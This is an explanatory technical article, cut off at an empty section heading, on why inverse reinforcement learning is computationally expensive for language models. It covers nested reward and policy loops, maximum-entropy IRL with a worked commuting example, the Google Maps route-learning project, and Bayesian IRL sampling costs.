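# The computational cost of nested optimization in inverse reinforcement learning for language models

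## What does inverse reinforcement learning compute, and why are its loops nested?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations of expert behaviour. The reward function assigns a number to each situation and action, and IRL chooses these numbers so that the expert's behaviour is optimal or nearly so. In ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), a designer supplies the reward function, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

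The inverse problem matters because designers often cannot write the reward down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where a driver weighs a safe following distance against speed, lane preference and a dislike of changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could state the weights. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning, a Google Maps project that estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. The project used a reward function with 360 million parameters and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

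The classical algorithms are computationally demanding because they solve an RL problem every time they change the candidate reward. To evaluate a reward, they first compute how an agent with that reward would behave. This takes a moment on a small grid of squares, but with a language model it requires a training run each time.

### Text generation as a decision process

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ and picks an action $a$; a transition rule then gives the probability of each next state, and the reward function pays out $r(s,a)$. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards along the way,

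$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation in these terms. The state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) produced so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. In their example, the state is "The color of the sky". The model picks "is", making the next state "The color of the sky is", and then picks "blue". The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches its length limit. The language model is the policy, and a response sampled from it token by token is a rollout.

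This process is unusual in two ways. First, its transition rule is deterministic and known in advance, since appending a given token to a text always produces the same result, whereas a robot has to learn what its motors will do. Second, it has no built-in reward. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, but generating text produces no comparable signal of quality, so researchers have to build the reward from data. They also have to choose the discount factor. Sun and van der Schaar point out that with $\gamma = 1$, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is worth as much as one of 300.

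### Fitting the policy directly, or through a reward

Given demonstrations, the obvious move is to skip the reward altogether. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), known in robotics as behaviour cloning, adjusts the policy to raise the probability of the demonstrated actions:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{demonstrations}} \big[\log \pi(a|s)\big].$$

For a language model, this means raising the probability of each token of a good response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The model never has to generate anything during training, and the training loop has no inner loop.

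IRL adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a reward function $r_\theta$. The demonstrations contain actions, not rewards, so IRL can't compare $r_\theta$ with them directly. It compares the expert's behavior with that of $\pi_\theta$, the policy that is optimal for $r_\theta$, and treats the reward as good if the two match. The loops are nested because every change to $\theta$ changes $\pi_\theta$, and finding the new $\pi_\theta$ takes another optimization.

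One reason to infer a reward instead of copying the expert directly is that a reward can describe a task more compactly than a policy. On a simulated grid, Abbeel and Ng compared their IRL algorithm with a learner that copied the expert's action wherever it had seen the expert and moved at random elsewhere. IRL came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations. The comparison was somewhat favorable to IRL, because the true reward was a weighted sum of 64 features that the algorithm was given from the start. Another reason is that a reward can help predict behavior when conditions change. Rawat and Rust cite a study of Danish car owners that estimated preferences under the country's long-standing high car tax, then used them to predict the effect of tax rates with little historical precedent. A model that had only copied past purchases would have had little basis for those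 predictions.

Many rewards explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell (2000) called this degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Every IRL method therefore needs a further rule for choosing among the candidate rewards.

### Propose, solve, compare, revise

The nesting is not quite inevitable. Ng and Russell began with the case in which the observer knows the expert's entire policy, state by state. There the problem is comparatively easy. For a fixed policy $\pi$ and a reward that depends only on the state, the vector of expected returns is

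$$V_\pi = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r,$$

where $P_\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under $\pi$. This is linear in $r$. The requirement that no other action would do better in any state is therefore a list of linear inequalities in $r$, and a linear program can pick one reward from among those that satisfy them. Nobody has to solve for a new policy at any point.

In practice, observers have only a finite set of trajectories. They can estimate how much reward the expert collected under a proposed $r$, but that estimate is of little use until they know how much other policies would have collected. There are far too many policies to try them all, so the inner solve finds the policy that does best under $r$, and observers compare the expert with that one. If it collects much more reward than the expert, $r$ is wrong.

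Abbeel and Ng turned this into a loop that still serves as the template. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where a feature might record whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane. A policy's expected return is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big]$$

collects its feature expectations, roughly how often each feature occurs when the agent follows $\pi$. The algorithm runs as follows.

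1. Start from an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights $w$, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is below a tolerance $\epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise run RL to find the optimal policy for the reward $w \cdot \phi$.
5. Compute or estimate the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

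When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the collected policies has feature expectations within $\epsilon$ of the expert's. That mixture's return is then within $\epsilon$ of the expert's for any reward weights of length at most 1, including the true ones. So the algorithm can match the expert without recovering the expert's reward, a point emphasized in its paper. *Inverse Optimization* (2021), a survey of the wider field, describes the general framework for margin-based IRL with almost the same loop.

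Step 2 is a small optimization over $k$ weights, one per feature. Step 4 is a complete RL problem. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop stops after a number of rounds of order

$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon},$$

and the number of states appears nowhere in this expression. A bigger world does not by itself call for more reward updates. It makes each inner solve dearer, and that is where the trouble lies for anything as large as a language model. In their driving simulator they ran 30 rounds, with a discretized version of the road for step 4.

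Their grid experiment had 128 by 128 squares, so 16,384 states, with four actions and $\gamma = 0.99$. They solved it exactly by value iteration, which repeatedly sweeps over all the states and updates the estimated return of each. Rawat and Rust put one sweep at order $|A||S|^2$ operations, for $|A|$ actions and $|S|$ states, if any state can lead to any other, which would be about a billion here. In a grid, each move reaches only a handful of neighbours, so about 260,000 operations are enough. Each sweep shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma$, so cutting it a hundredfold takes about 460 sweeps. One inner solve then needs around 120 million operations, and 30 rounds need 3.6 billion, which a present-day laptop can do in seconds.

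Language models can't use this table-based approach because even ten-token responses from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens have about $10^{47}$ possibilities, too many for any computer to sweep over. The inner solve instead has to train a neural network with gradient updates on its own rollouts. Roboticists had already faced the same problem with continuous motion. *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) lists the need to solve the forward problem as one of the two main reasons why effective algorithms of this kind are hard to design.

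### The same loop in economics

Economists used this nested structure more than a decade before Ng and Russell. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied how Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace an engine. Rust looked for the costs that made Zurcher's record of replacements most probable. His procedure guesses the costs, solves for the replacement policy that is optimal under them, computes the probability of Zurcher's actual choices under that policy and revises the guess. The solution of the decision problem is a fixed point, a set of values that another iteration leaves unchanged. In *Nested Fixed Point Maximum Likelihood Algorithm*, his description of the software, Rust explains that the algorithm gets its name because the fixed-point computation is a subroutine nested within an ordinary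 likelihood search.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) proves that Rust's method is equivalent to maximum causal entropy IRL, a leading form of IRL in machine learning, when rewards are linear in known features. Both methods must recompute the optimal values at every gradient step. A step can also require more than one solve. *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2026) points out that the gradient in Rust's method depends on further fixed points, one for each parameter, and a neural network has a great many parameters. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the nested method as statistically right but hard to carry out.

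Hotz and Miller (1993) found a way round the repeated solves. In the usual version of the model, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value, so that

$$\log \pi(a|s) - \log \pi(b|s) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The choice frequencies in the data therefore already reveal differences in value. Hotz and Miller estimated the policy from the data first. They then computed values under that estimated policy, where Rust had computed them under the optimal policy for each candidate reward, and fitted the reward to the result. Evaluating a fixed policy is much easier than finding the best one, though *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* cautions that a simpler fixed-point equation remains.

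The drawback is that the result depends on the first estimate of the expert's policy. Where data are sparse, that estimate is poor, and its errors carry over into the values and then into the reward. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) reduced this dependence by using the improved policy as the next estimate and repeating the procedure. According to Sanghvi and colleagues, this converges to Rust's answer if the first estimate is close enough to the optimal policy. For language models, the counterpart of the first estimation step is SFT, which also estimates the expert's policy from data.

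### What a run costs

The expense of all these methods fits one formula:

**total cost = K × (M × cost of a policy step + cost of a reward step)**

K is the number of reward updates in the run, and M is the number of policy steps in each inner solve. In the grid example, K is 30, M is about 460, and a policy step is one sweep. For a language model, a policy step is a gradient update plus any rollouts it needs. A reward step compares the expert with the current policy and changes the reward accordingly. It usually needs rollouts too, to sample the current policy's behaviour.

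| Family | K | M | Rollouts while learning the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical nested methods | large | large | yes, unless the state space is small enough for exact computation |
| Alternating methods | large | about 1 | yes |
| Offline soft-Q methods | large | no separate inner solve | none |
| RLHF | 1 | large | none once the comparisons exist |

Alternating methods reduce M by updating the reward before the policy is optimal. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that takes one policy improvement step, samples one trajectory from the new policy and one from the expert's demonstrations, updates the reward, and repeats. Because each reward update relies on a policy that is not yet optimal, K may have to rise, so the total saving may be less than a factor of M. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge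 the risk of instability and have the policy adapt on a faster timescale than the reward. They prove that the method comes within $\epsilon$ of a stationary solution after on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ updates to each of the policy and the reward, and every round still needs a rollout.

Offline soft-Q methods avoid rollouts by training only on the demonstrations. They learn a single soft Q-function, which gives, for each state and action, the expected future reward plus an entropy bonus (extra reward for spreading probability over several actions). This function determines both a policy and a reward, so the methods don't need to optimize a separate policy.

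Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) reduces K to 1, if fitting the whole reward counts as a single update. It can do this because people label which of two responses is better, and a program can fit the reward to those labels directly, without working out what an optimal policy would do. A demonstration shows one good response but not which responses it was better than. After fitting the reward, RLHF optimizes a policy against it once, in M steps.

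That last stage can also follow the other methods, but its compute should then be counted separately, because the formula includes it only for RLHF. Even when learning the reward takes little compute, using it to train a new model or to continue training the old one still requires an RL run.

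## Why does maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning need a new policy for each reward update?

Most later methods build on maximum-entropy IRL, whose gradient has two terms. The first is an average over the demonstrations, and the second is an average over the behaviour of a policy that is optimal for the current reward. Every reward update changes which policy is optimal.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed the method to model how taxi drivers in Pittsburgh choose their routes. Because real drivers are inconsistent, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can match their feature expectations only with a mixture of policies, and many mixtures match them equally well. Ziebart and colleagues resolved this ambiguity with the principle of maximum entropy. Of all the probability distributions over routes that match the drivers' feature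 expectations, they chose the most spread out, because any other would imply preferences that the data don't support.

### The likelihood and its gradient

When every action has a certain outcome, as on a road map or in a text, the principle leads to

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{R_\theta(\tau')},$$

where $\tau$ is a whole trajectory and $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the total reward along it. Two routes with the same reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as probable. The partition function $Z(\theta)$ runs over all possible trajectories, which for a language model means every possible response to the prompt.

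The best reward is the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. Their average log-likelihood is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \text{demonstrations}}\big[R_\theta(\tau)\big] - \log Z(\theta).$$

The first term alone would grow without limit if the reward of everything went up. The second term prevents this, because adding the same amount to every trajectory's reward raises $\log Z$ by that amount too. Its derivative is

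$$\nabla \log Z(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)} \sum_{\tau} e^{R_\theta(\tau)}\, \nabla R_\theta(\tau) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, \nabla R_\theta(\tau),$$

so the gradient of the log-likelihood is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\nabla R_\theta(\tau)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\big[\nabla R_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $\nabla R_\theta(\tau)$ is the trajectory's feature counts. The gradient is then the expert's feature expectations minus the model's, and it is zero when the two match.

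The first expectation needs only the dataset. The second needs $p_\theta$, and this is where the inner solve comes in, because $\log Z$ is the answer to an optimization problem:

$$\log Z(\theta) = \max_\pi \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R_\theta(\tau)\big] + H(\pi) \Big\}.$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy's choices along a trajectory. The maximizing policy, $\pi_\theta$, is called the soft optimal policy, and it produces trajectories with exactly the probabilities $p_\theta$. Finding it is an RL problem that must be solved for each new $\theta$.

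Once a program has found the optimal policy $\pi_\theta$ for the current reward, it can treat that policy as fixed when it differentiates $\log Z$ with respect to $\theta$. This avoids differentiating through the whole training run, which may have taken thousands of gradient steps. Changing $\theta$ does change $\pi_\theta$, but the slope of the inner objective with respect to the policy is zero at the maximum, so a small shift in the policy has no first-order effect on $\log Z$. Only the direct effect of $\theta$ on the rewards remains. This cancellation depends on being at the optimum, so it is not guaranteed for methods that stop the inner solve early.

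### Soft values and visit counts

Listing all the trajectories is hopeless even on a modest map, since their number grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues instead made two passes over the states. The backward pass starts at the destination, where the value is 0, and works outwards:

$$Q(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi_\theta(a|s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)},$$

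where $s'$ is the state to which action $a$ leads. This is the soft Bellman recursion. Ordinary value iteration would set $V(s)$ to the largest $Q(s,a)$, whereas the logarithm of summed exponentials is a soft maximum that lies a little higher. With two actions worth 3 and 1, it comes to 3.13. Unrolling the recursion shows that $e^{V(s)}$ is the sum of exponentiated rewards over all trajectories from $s$ to the destination, so $V$ at the starting state is $\log Z$.

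The forward pass then follows the policy from the start and counts how often it reaches each state:

$$D(s_{\text{start}}) = 1, \qquad D(s') = \sum_{(s,a)\,\to\, s'} D(s)\, \pi_\theta(a|s).$$

On a map with loops, the program does this one time step at a time and sums the results. Weighting each action's reward gradient by $D(s)\,\pi_\theta(a|s)$ and summing gives the second term of $\nabla L$ exactly, without sampling any trajectories.

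Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the gradient from the soft values. The log-probability of each demonstrated action is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Along a trajectory the value terms cancel in pairs, which leaves the total reward minus $V$ at the starting state. Differentiating the recursion then gives

$$\nabla V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla r_\theta(s,a) + \nabla V(s')\big],$$

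which unrolls into the expected sum of reward gradients under $\pi_\theta$. With deterministic transitions, this spares the method the further fixed points, one per parameter, that the gradient in Rust's procedure depends on. Only the value at the start survives the cancellation, and a single forward pass supplies its gradient in all the parameters at once. With random transitions, the cancellation is exact only if the demonstrations reflect the true transition probabilities, and a finite sample does so only roughly.

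Random transitions also require a change to the model. The 2008 version weights each trajectory by the probabilities of its transitions, so a large enough reward can outweigh those probabilities, however low they are. Gleave and Toyer show that this makes the modelled agent risk-seeking. Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, avoids this by counting only the entropy of the agent's own choices. The two versions are equivalent when transitions are deterministic, as they are in text generation.

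### A worked example

Suppose a driver commutes from home to work. Roads lead from home to a bridge and to the town centre. The driver can go from the bridge straight to work or through the centre, and the only road from the centre leads to work. That makes four states and three routes. The reward has two parameters, one for visiting the bridge and one for visiting the centre. Of four recorded trips, two crossed the bridge and went straight to work, one crossed the bridge and then went through the centre, and one went through the centre only. The driver visited the bridge on 0.75 of the trips and the centre on 0.5.

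Both parameters start at 0. The centre has one exit, so its soft value is $\log 1 = 0$. The bridge has two exits, each worth 0, so its value is $\log 2 = 0.693$. The value at home is $\log(e^{0.693} + e^0) = \log 3 = 1.099$, as expected for three routes of equal reward. The resulting policy chooses the bridge with probability 2/3, and from there chooses the centre with probability 1/2. The expected number of visits is therefore 0.667 for the bridge and $1/3 + 2/3 \times 1/2 = 0.667$ for the centre.

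The gradient is 0.75 − 0.667 = 0.083 for the bridge and 0.5 − 0.667 = −0.167 for the centre. With a step size of 2, the parameters become 0.167 and −0.333. The values at the bridge and at home are now out of date, so both passes have to run again.

| | First reward (0, 0) | Second reward (0.167, −0.333) |
|---|---|---|
| Soft value at the centre | 0 | 0 |
| Soft value at the bridge | 0.693 | 0.540 |
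| Soft value at home | 1.099 | 1.010 |
| Probability of bridge from home | 0.667 | 0.739 |
| Probability of centre from bridge | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| Expected visits to bridge, centre | 0.667, 0.667 | 0.739, 0.570 |
| Gradient for bridge, centre | 0.083, −0.167 | 0.011, −0.070 |

A program that skipped the second run and reused the old visit counts would get the first gradient again, which is more than seven times too large for the bridge and more than twice too large for the centre. If it never recomputed the counts, the gradient would stay the same and the reward would keep changing without limit. Recomputing them at each update lets the procedure converge, here at 0 for the bridge and −0.693 for the centre. With those parameters, the three routes have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, as in the recorded trips.

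### The cost of one reward update

A backward sweep takes about as many operations as a sweep of ordinary value iteration, so the backward pass over a horizon of $T$ steps takes on the order of $T|S|^2|A|$ operations. The forward pass takes about the same number. If each action has only one outcome, the count for each pass falls to the order of $T|S||A|$. Neither count depends on the number of reward parameters. A neural-network reward adds computation for evaluation and backpropagation, but the planning computation stays the same.

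Demonstrations of different lengths can add to the computation for each gradient. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) gives an exact algorithm for trajectories of up to $L$ steps, which takes on the order of $|S|^2|A|L^2$ operations per gradient. The extra factor of $L$ arises because the backward pass runs separately for each possible total length. Snoswell and colleagues removed it by adding a dummy state that pads every shorter trajectory to length $L$ without changing its reward.

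In route planning, computation can also grow with the number of destinations. Each destination defines a slightly different decision process with its own values, so a reward update needs a separate backward pass for each destination in the batch of trips. Prompts are similar for language models, since each one starts a different set of possible responses.

### Stopping the inner solve early

The obvious way to reduce computation is to stop the backward pass before it converges. With discounting, the resulting error has a simple bound. The soft Bellman recursion is a contraction, as *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes, so errors in $V$ shrink with each sweep, as in ordinary value iteration. If the values are within $\epsilon$ of the true values when the pass stops, one more application of the recursion gives action log-probabilities within $2\gamma\epsilon$ of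 the true ones. These errors can accumulate along a trajectory. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\gamma$ close to 1 and a route of 100 steps, the log-probability of the whole route could be off by almost 2 at worst, so its probability could be off by a factor of about 7.

The commuting example shows how such an error distorts the learned reward. Suppose that the backward pass starts from scratch at every update, with value 0 at work and minus infinity elsewhere, and stops after two sweeps. Two sweeps are too few for the three-leg route, over the bridge and through the centre, to count towards the values at home. The policy there therefore undervalues the bridge, because it misses one of the two ways on from it. The reward updates compensate by raising the reward for the bridge, which settles at 0.405 instead of the correct 0, even though the truncated policy matches the recorded visits exactly. An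 agent that fully optimized this reward would cross the bridge on 82 per cent of its trips, against 75 per cent in the data.

The example also shows why the error may go undetected. An unfinished policy scores lower on the inner objective than the optimal one, so using its score in place of $\log Z$ underestimates $\log Z$ and overestimates the likelihood. The reward then seems to fit better than it does, and more reward updates with the same truncated solve will not correct the error.

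With a warm start, the program instead keeps the values from the previous reward and improves them with a few sweeps. While the reward is changing, the values lag behind it and the gradient is inexact. If the reward and the values both stop changing, the values satisfy the recursion for that reward and the gradient is exact. The alternating method of Zeng and colleagues relies on this kind of warm start, and they attribute its potential instability to the mismatch between the current policy and the optimal one.

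A warm start saves more work when the reward has changed less. If no individual reward changes by more than $\delta$, the correct values shift by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the old values are wrong by at most 0.1, and about 230 sweeps reduce the error to 0.01. Starting from values that are off by 100 takes about 920 sweeps, so the warm start cuts the work to a quarter in this example. Running only one sweep per update would leave the values lagging behind the reward.

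Small errors in the second term can matter too. Snoswell and colleagues found that the algorithm published in 2008 only approximates the visit counts, which Ziebart confirmed to them. They also found that most online implementations had followed that algorithm. In their experiments, exact counts improved the learned rewards.

### Road networks from Pittsburgh to the world

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on a road network with over 300,000 states (road segments) and 900,000 actions (transitions at intersections). They used location records from 25 taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They described each road segment by 22 features, such as its speed limit and number of lanes. On held-out trips, the predicted route shared an average of 78.8 per cent of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that picked the fastest route.

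The inner problem solved during training was smaller than 300,000 states would imply. Training used a fixed class of "reasonably good paths" instead of summing over all routes through the network, which made it much faster and limited the number of routes that looped. The algorithm could have handled the full set in polynomial time, but this would have required considerable computation. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, the backward pass would examine 900 million transitions for a single destination, and the training set contained roughly 1,850 trips.

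Fifteen years later, the Google Maps project, which *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes in full, used a network of 200 million states. Nearly all of its reward parameters were separate parameters for each connection in the network. The final training run took 1.4 GPU-years, or about 12,000 hours on a single graphics processor. For driving, the share of routes that exactly matched the traveller's choice rose from 42.8 per cent, with travel times and hand-tuned penalties, to 49.6 per cent. This gain of 16 per cent was the lower of the two reported. The higher gain, for two-wheelers, came from a test in nine metropolitan areas, because two-wheeler data did not exist worldwide.

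Most of the engineering went into reducing the compute needed for the inner solve. The team divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each in parallel. They also compressed the road graph by merging each segment that had only one exit with the segment after it. On a test graph of about 124,000 nodes, this compression and a related trick raised training speed from 0.37 to 0.99 steps per second with almost no effect on accuracy.

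The team also made training 16 per cent faster, with no loss of accuracy, by choosing better starting values. The usual backward pass starts with no information except at the destination, so it needs at least as many sweeps as there are steps from the farthest state. The team instead started with the reward of the single best route from each state, which Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, finds quickly. That route is one term in the sum that defines the soft value, so the starting values are closer to the answer.

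They next truncated the soft planning, so that the modelled driver weighs up all routes for the next $H$ steps and then follows the single best route to the destination. Training was 70 per cent faster with $H = 10$ than with the full recursion. With the same type of reward model, a maximum-margin method with no soft planning exactly matched 46.8 per cent of driving routes in the nine test areas. A method with one soft step matched 49.9 per cent, the truncated method 50.3 per cent and the full recursion 50.1 per cent.

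The team suggests that real drivers may also plan carefully for a short distance and approximate the rest, which would make the truncated model more accurate. The evidence for an improvement is weak, because the p-value for the difference between 50.3 and 50.1 per cent was 0.051. The result is much better evidence that truncation did not harm route prediction. However, this truncation is mild because Dijkstra's algorithm still carries rewards back from the destination, however distant, to the horizon, whereas the two-sweep solve in the commuting example lost a route. The test also measured how well the predicted routes matched real ones, so it does not show whether the learned rewards were closer to what drivers want.

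Full soft planning had a further weakness on these networks, which have no discounting. When rewards came close to zero, the training loss jumped suddenly, and the team proved why. If every step offers two ways on, there are $2^n$ paths of $n$ steps. With a reward of −1 per step, their combined weight is $2^n e^{-n}$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. With −0.5 per step it grows, so the sum over all paths is infinite and the recursion never settles on a usable policy. An ordinary reward update can therefore make the inner problem unsolvable. The truncated method cannot fail in this way, but for full soft planning the team managed the problem with careful starting values, step sizes and stopping rules.

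Road networks keep the computation low in all three parts of IRL. The inner solve is fast because a computer can list the states, the map gives the transitions in advance, and shortest-path algorithms do much of the planning. Sampling is unnecessary because the forward pass computes the expected visits directly. Using the finished reward also takes little computation. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes computing the reward of every connection once, storing the results and answering each request with a fast graph search. Without a list of states, the second term of the gradient has to be estimated from rollouts, and the estimate is correct only if the policy that generates them is optimal for the current reward.

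## Why is the Bayesian version more expensive still?

Maximum-entropy IRL returns a single reward function, while Bayesian IRL returns a probability distribution over reward functions, which shows how far the demonstrations narrow down the possibilities. The original way to compute that distribution is to try thousands of candidate rewards and find the optimal policy for each one.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) motivates the approach with a small example. An expert keeps returning to one state, where its usual action leads at random back to that state or to one of two others. The expert may value that state, or it may value either of the others and return only because that is how to reach it. At least three quite different rewards fit this behaviour, and a method that outputs only one leaves out the others.

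A distribution over rewards is useful when mistakes cause serious harm or when researchers can pay for more demonstrations. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) is motivated by medicine, where a cautious system should avoid treatments that would be bad under some plausible reward. The distribution also shows in which situations the demonstrations give little information about the reward, so a researcher can ask the expert about those next.

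The evidence for these benefits is mixed. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) tested both uses. In a simulated lunar landing task, choosing the next demonstration by uncertainty worked much better than choosing it at random. Acting cautiously helped less. On small grids, with a near-exact distribution, a policy optimized for the worst tenth of plausible rewards scored 62.1 on that measure, while a policy that ignored risk scored 59.9. The standard errors were above 2 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

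Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the mean reward also has the highest expected return over the distribution of rewards, because a fixed policy's return is linear in the reward. Someone who only wants to maximize expected return therefore needs just the mean. But there is no formula for the mean, so they still have to estimate it from many sampled rewards.

### The posterior

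Bayesian IRL starts from a prior $P(R)$, which gives the probability of each reward function before anyone sees the expert. It then assumes that the expert usually, though not always, picks actions of high value. Given demonstrations $D$, the posterior is

$$P(R \mid D) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_{(s,a) \in D} \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a;R)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha Q^*(s,b;R)}}.$$

Here $Q^*(s,a;R)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the optimal policy for $R$. The number $\alpha$ measures confidence in the expert. If two actions have $Q^*$ values of 3 and 2, an expert with $\alpha = 1$ picks the better one 73 per cent of the time, and one with $\alpha = 5$ picks it more than 99 per cent of the time.

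The prior can express a belief that most states carry almost no reward, or that a few goal states carry a lot. A Laplace prior, for example, favours rewards near zero. When the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's earlier linear program returns the single most probable reward under this prior.

The computational difficulty is in computing $Q^*$. Like the soft values in maximum-entropy IRL, $Q^*$ requires solving an RL problem for each $R$, although it is the ordinary optimal value, without an entropy bonus.

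### How PolicyWalk samples rewards

Ramachandran and Amir use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that step through possible answers and, in the long run, visit each in proportion to its probability. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, works on a grid with spacing $\delta$, where each point is a reward vector with one entry per state.

1. Pick a random reward vector $R$ and find its optimal policy $\pi$.
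2. Propose a neighbouring vector $\tilde R$, which differs from $R$ by $\delta$ in one entry.
3. Compute the value of every action under $\tilde R$, assuming that the agent follows $\pi$ afterwards. If some action beats the one $\pi$ chooses, repair the policy by running policy iteration (alternately evaluating and improving a policy) from $\pi$.
4. Divide the posterior probability of $\tilde R$ by that of $R$.
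5. If the ratio is at least 1, move to $\tilde R$. Otherwise move with probability equal to the ratio, and stay at $R$ if the move fails. Record the current reward and return to step 2.

The posterior's overall normalizing constant cancels in step 4, so the algorithm doesn't have to sum over all possible rewards. Step 3 also saves work, because the values are a linear function of the rewards while $\pi$ stays optimal, and a few steps of policy iteration usually suffice when it stops being optimal. But checking whether $\pi$ is still optimal requires listing every state and action, and there is no comparable test for a neural-network policy.

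A rejected proposal takes as much computation as an accepted one, because calculating the ratio in step 4 already requires $Q^*$ for $\tilde R$. Successive samples are also nearly identical, since each accepted move changes one entry by $\delta$. Larger jumps would make the samples more varied, but *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) explains that they also tend to raise the rejection rate.

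### What 10,000 proposals buy

On Abbeel and Ng's grid of 16,384 squares, 30 full solves took about 3.6 billion operations. A sampler that made 10,000 proposals on the same grid, with a full solve for each, would use 1.2 trillion operations, 333 times as many. If it accepted 30 per cent of the proposals, 840 billion of those operations would be for the 7,000 it rejected. Even if repairing the old policy took only a tenth of the work of a full solve, the total would still be 33 times Abbeel and Ng's.

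Those 10,000 proposals also explore very little of the reward space. Suppose the reward has 64 weights, as in Abbeel and Ng's experiment, and each proposal changes one of them. Each weight then receives about 156 proposals and makes 47 moves. Steps up and down partly cancel, so after 47 moves a weight is typically about $7\delta$ from where it started. If its plausible range is $20\delta$ wide, the chain needs around 400 moves per weight to cross it, or about 85,000 proposals in total. With a separate reward for each square, as in the original PolicyWalk, 10,000 proposals would not reach every square even once.

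Ramachandran and Amir prove a more general bound. With a uniform prior and $N$ states, PolicyWalk gets within $\epsilon$ of the posterior in $O(N^2 \log(1/\epsilon))$ steps. For 16,384 states, $N^2$ is about 268 million. The proof requires every reward to be at most of order $1/N$, which they consider harmless because the rewards can be scaled up afterwards without changing the optimal policy. But smaller rewards make the modelled expert more random unless $\alpha$ rises to compensate. If $\alpha$ rises in proportion to $N$, the bound from the same proof grows exponentially with $N$.

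In the cost formula, K becomes the number of proposals, each of which needs its own inner solve. Chan and van der Schaar note that training a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates action values, easily takes hours. At one hour per solve, 10,000 proposals would take 417 days. The proposals in a single chain can't be divided among machines to run in parallel, because each one starts from the result of the last. Separate chains can run in parallel, but each must first run long enough to reach the plausible rewards.

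### Replacing the likelihood

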